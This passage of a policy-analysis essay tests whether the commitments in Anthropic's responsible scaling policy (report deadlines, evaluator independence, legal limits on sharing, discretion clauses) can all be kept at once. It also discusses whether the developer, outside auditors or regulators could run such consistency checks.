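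The same test gives a less clear result for a nearby rule. In section 4 of the policy, Anthropic promises to share "final, unredacted" reports with at least 200 employees, and that sentence makes no exception for legal limits. Suppose a report contains material that only 50 employees may legally see. Anthropic could then share the full report unlawfully, show it to too few people, or leave out material that R4 requires. On a literal reading, Anthropic cannot keep R4, the promise to staff and the duty to obey the law all at once in that situation, though it can keep any two.

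Many readers would assume that a promise to share information never requires a company to break the law. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes judgment calls on interpretation, could adopt that reading. There is also no evidence that Anthropic has had a report containing such material. The sentence may still have a gap, which Anthropic could close by copying the exception from section 3.6.2.

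### Testing a rule before adopting it

A developer can also use a joint check to test a change before making it. For example, Anthropic hopes that external reviewers will eventually finish before the Board and the Trust review a report, and it "may require this later".

The difficult case is a report that needs approval from both the Board and the Trust. The policy requires this when Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks other developers' models already pose. This check assumes that approval has to come before publication, that the Board and the Trust need at least one day, and that reviewers can't receive a finished report before its coverage date. If the reviewers take the 30 days the policy allows them, Anthropic can publish no earlier than day 31, but R2 requires publication by day 30.

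Four rules produce this clash:

- the 30-day limit on the coverage date,
- the 30 days for reviewers,
- the new rule that they finish first, and
- approval before publication.

Removing any one of them leaves enough time, so a check of every group of three would pass. In practice the report would be even later, because Anthropic also needs time to finish writing after the coverage date. Anthropic could avoid the problem by giving reviewers two weeks or by allowing an older coverage date when a report needs approval.

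### With and without discretion

Vague wording can make almost any set of commitments satisfiable, so a checker should run each test twice, once with the clauses that leave decisions to the developer's judgment and once without them. In the second run, the checker replaces each of those judgments with a fact about the situation.

R6 contains two such judgments. A model counts as highly capable only "if we conclude" that it crosses the threshold. A report counts as significantly redacted if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the Board or the Trust judges that it is.

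With the legal exception removed, these clauses hide the three-way conflict whenever the Trust hasn't asked for a review. A solver with full discretion can set Anthropic to never reach the conclusion, or set none of the four to make the judgment, so that R6 doesn't apply and Anthropic can skip the review. The conflict reappears when the solver lacks that discretion. A useful result would therefore state that full access, legal compliance and independence are compatible in this situation only if nobody triggers the review.

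With the legal exception in place, all 24 situations pass in both runs, so the rules' consistency doesn't depend on Anthropic's discretion. However, Anthropic can often decide whether a review takes place. The Trust can require a review by asking for one, but it had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Replacing a judgment with a fact can be difficult. Under the policy's definition, a report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the August report. Anthropic put the acceleration of its research at "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version, and added in the private one that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible. Someone could reasonably argue that readers needed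 the second statement to assess the first. The checker should not try to settle this, but should run the check twice, once treating the report as significantly redacted and once not.

Anthropic also has discretion to revise the policy, and it can publish a new version on the day that version takes effect. The checker has to hold the text fixed, because otherwise a solver could remove every conflict by rewriting it.

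Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify, and that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is too immature to support such claims. This is a serious problem for any audit that has to establish whether a safeguard is adequate. A joint check can avoid part of the problem by asking what a developer must do if the safeguard is adequate and what it must do if it isn't, but someone still has to find out which condition holds.

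### Promising less

Weakening a promise never creates a conflict, so a developer can always pass a joint check by promising less. The check cannot show whether an exception is sensible or a retreat from the promise.

For example, Anthropic could resolve the three-way conflict by restoring the legal exception, accepting reviewers who own its shares, or giving up full access. All three repairs would pass a joint check, but the first affects only material that the law already restricts, while the other two would weaken every review. Reducing the audience for unredacted reports from all regular-clearance staff to 200 people also makes the policy easier to keep. Anthropic's reason was that some material is too sensitive to share so widely, which a joint check can't assess.

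Weaker promises aren't always worse. GovAI considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But it also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A checker can at least publish a list of what each new version allows that the old one ruled out, so that readers can judge what the developer gave up to be consistent.

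A pass also doesn't show that the promised work is any good. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that on other evidence. The report could have followed every rule in the table and still had these faults.

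### Who could run the check

The developer is the easiest party to start with, because it knows its own contracts, deadlines and staff. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer already reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. If the officer compares one contract at a time with the policy, the review will miss any conflict that arises only when two contracts are considered together. The officer would need a single list of all the company's commitments, including those in laws and contracts. Somebody who didn't write the policy should do a second encoding, since a company has an incentive to choose readings that let it pass.

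An outside auditor has less reason to prefer a particular answer than the developer does. Anthropic already promises to commission a third-party review of its procedural compliance about once a year, and a joint check could be part of it. The published text is enough for a first pass, but testing realistic situations requires private facts, such as how many employees have a clearance and what reviewers' contracts allow.

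Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and shouldn't hold equity in the company. Six METR employees now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. But they can't see legally privileged information, so an auditor with that access might need its own lawyer to work out what the law allows.

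Auditors at OpenAI may find it harder to get the facts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which staff the evaluator, Apollo Research, can speak to, and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property.

An auditor also needs the right to publish unfavorable findings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. Under METR's newer agreement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. A joint check may be easier to publish than a risk assessment, because the auditor can give a yes-or-no answer in place of secret details. For example, the auditor can explain the three-way conflict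 by saying that no cleared reviewer is independent, without revealing the classified results.

A regulator would need the power to demand private documents, and staff who understand both the law and the technology. It could compare several developers' commitments at once, which no single developer can do. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a proposal by Amodei under which government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and regulators could block training or release if the risks were unacceptable. Such a regulator would have to check its own orders along with the developer's promises, since a new order can create a conflict. Governments can also change facts that developers have to take as given. In the constructed example, granting one independent reviewer a security clearance would resolve the conflict without weakening any promise.
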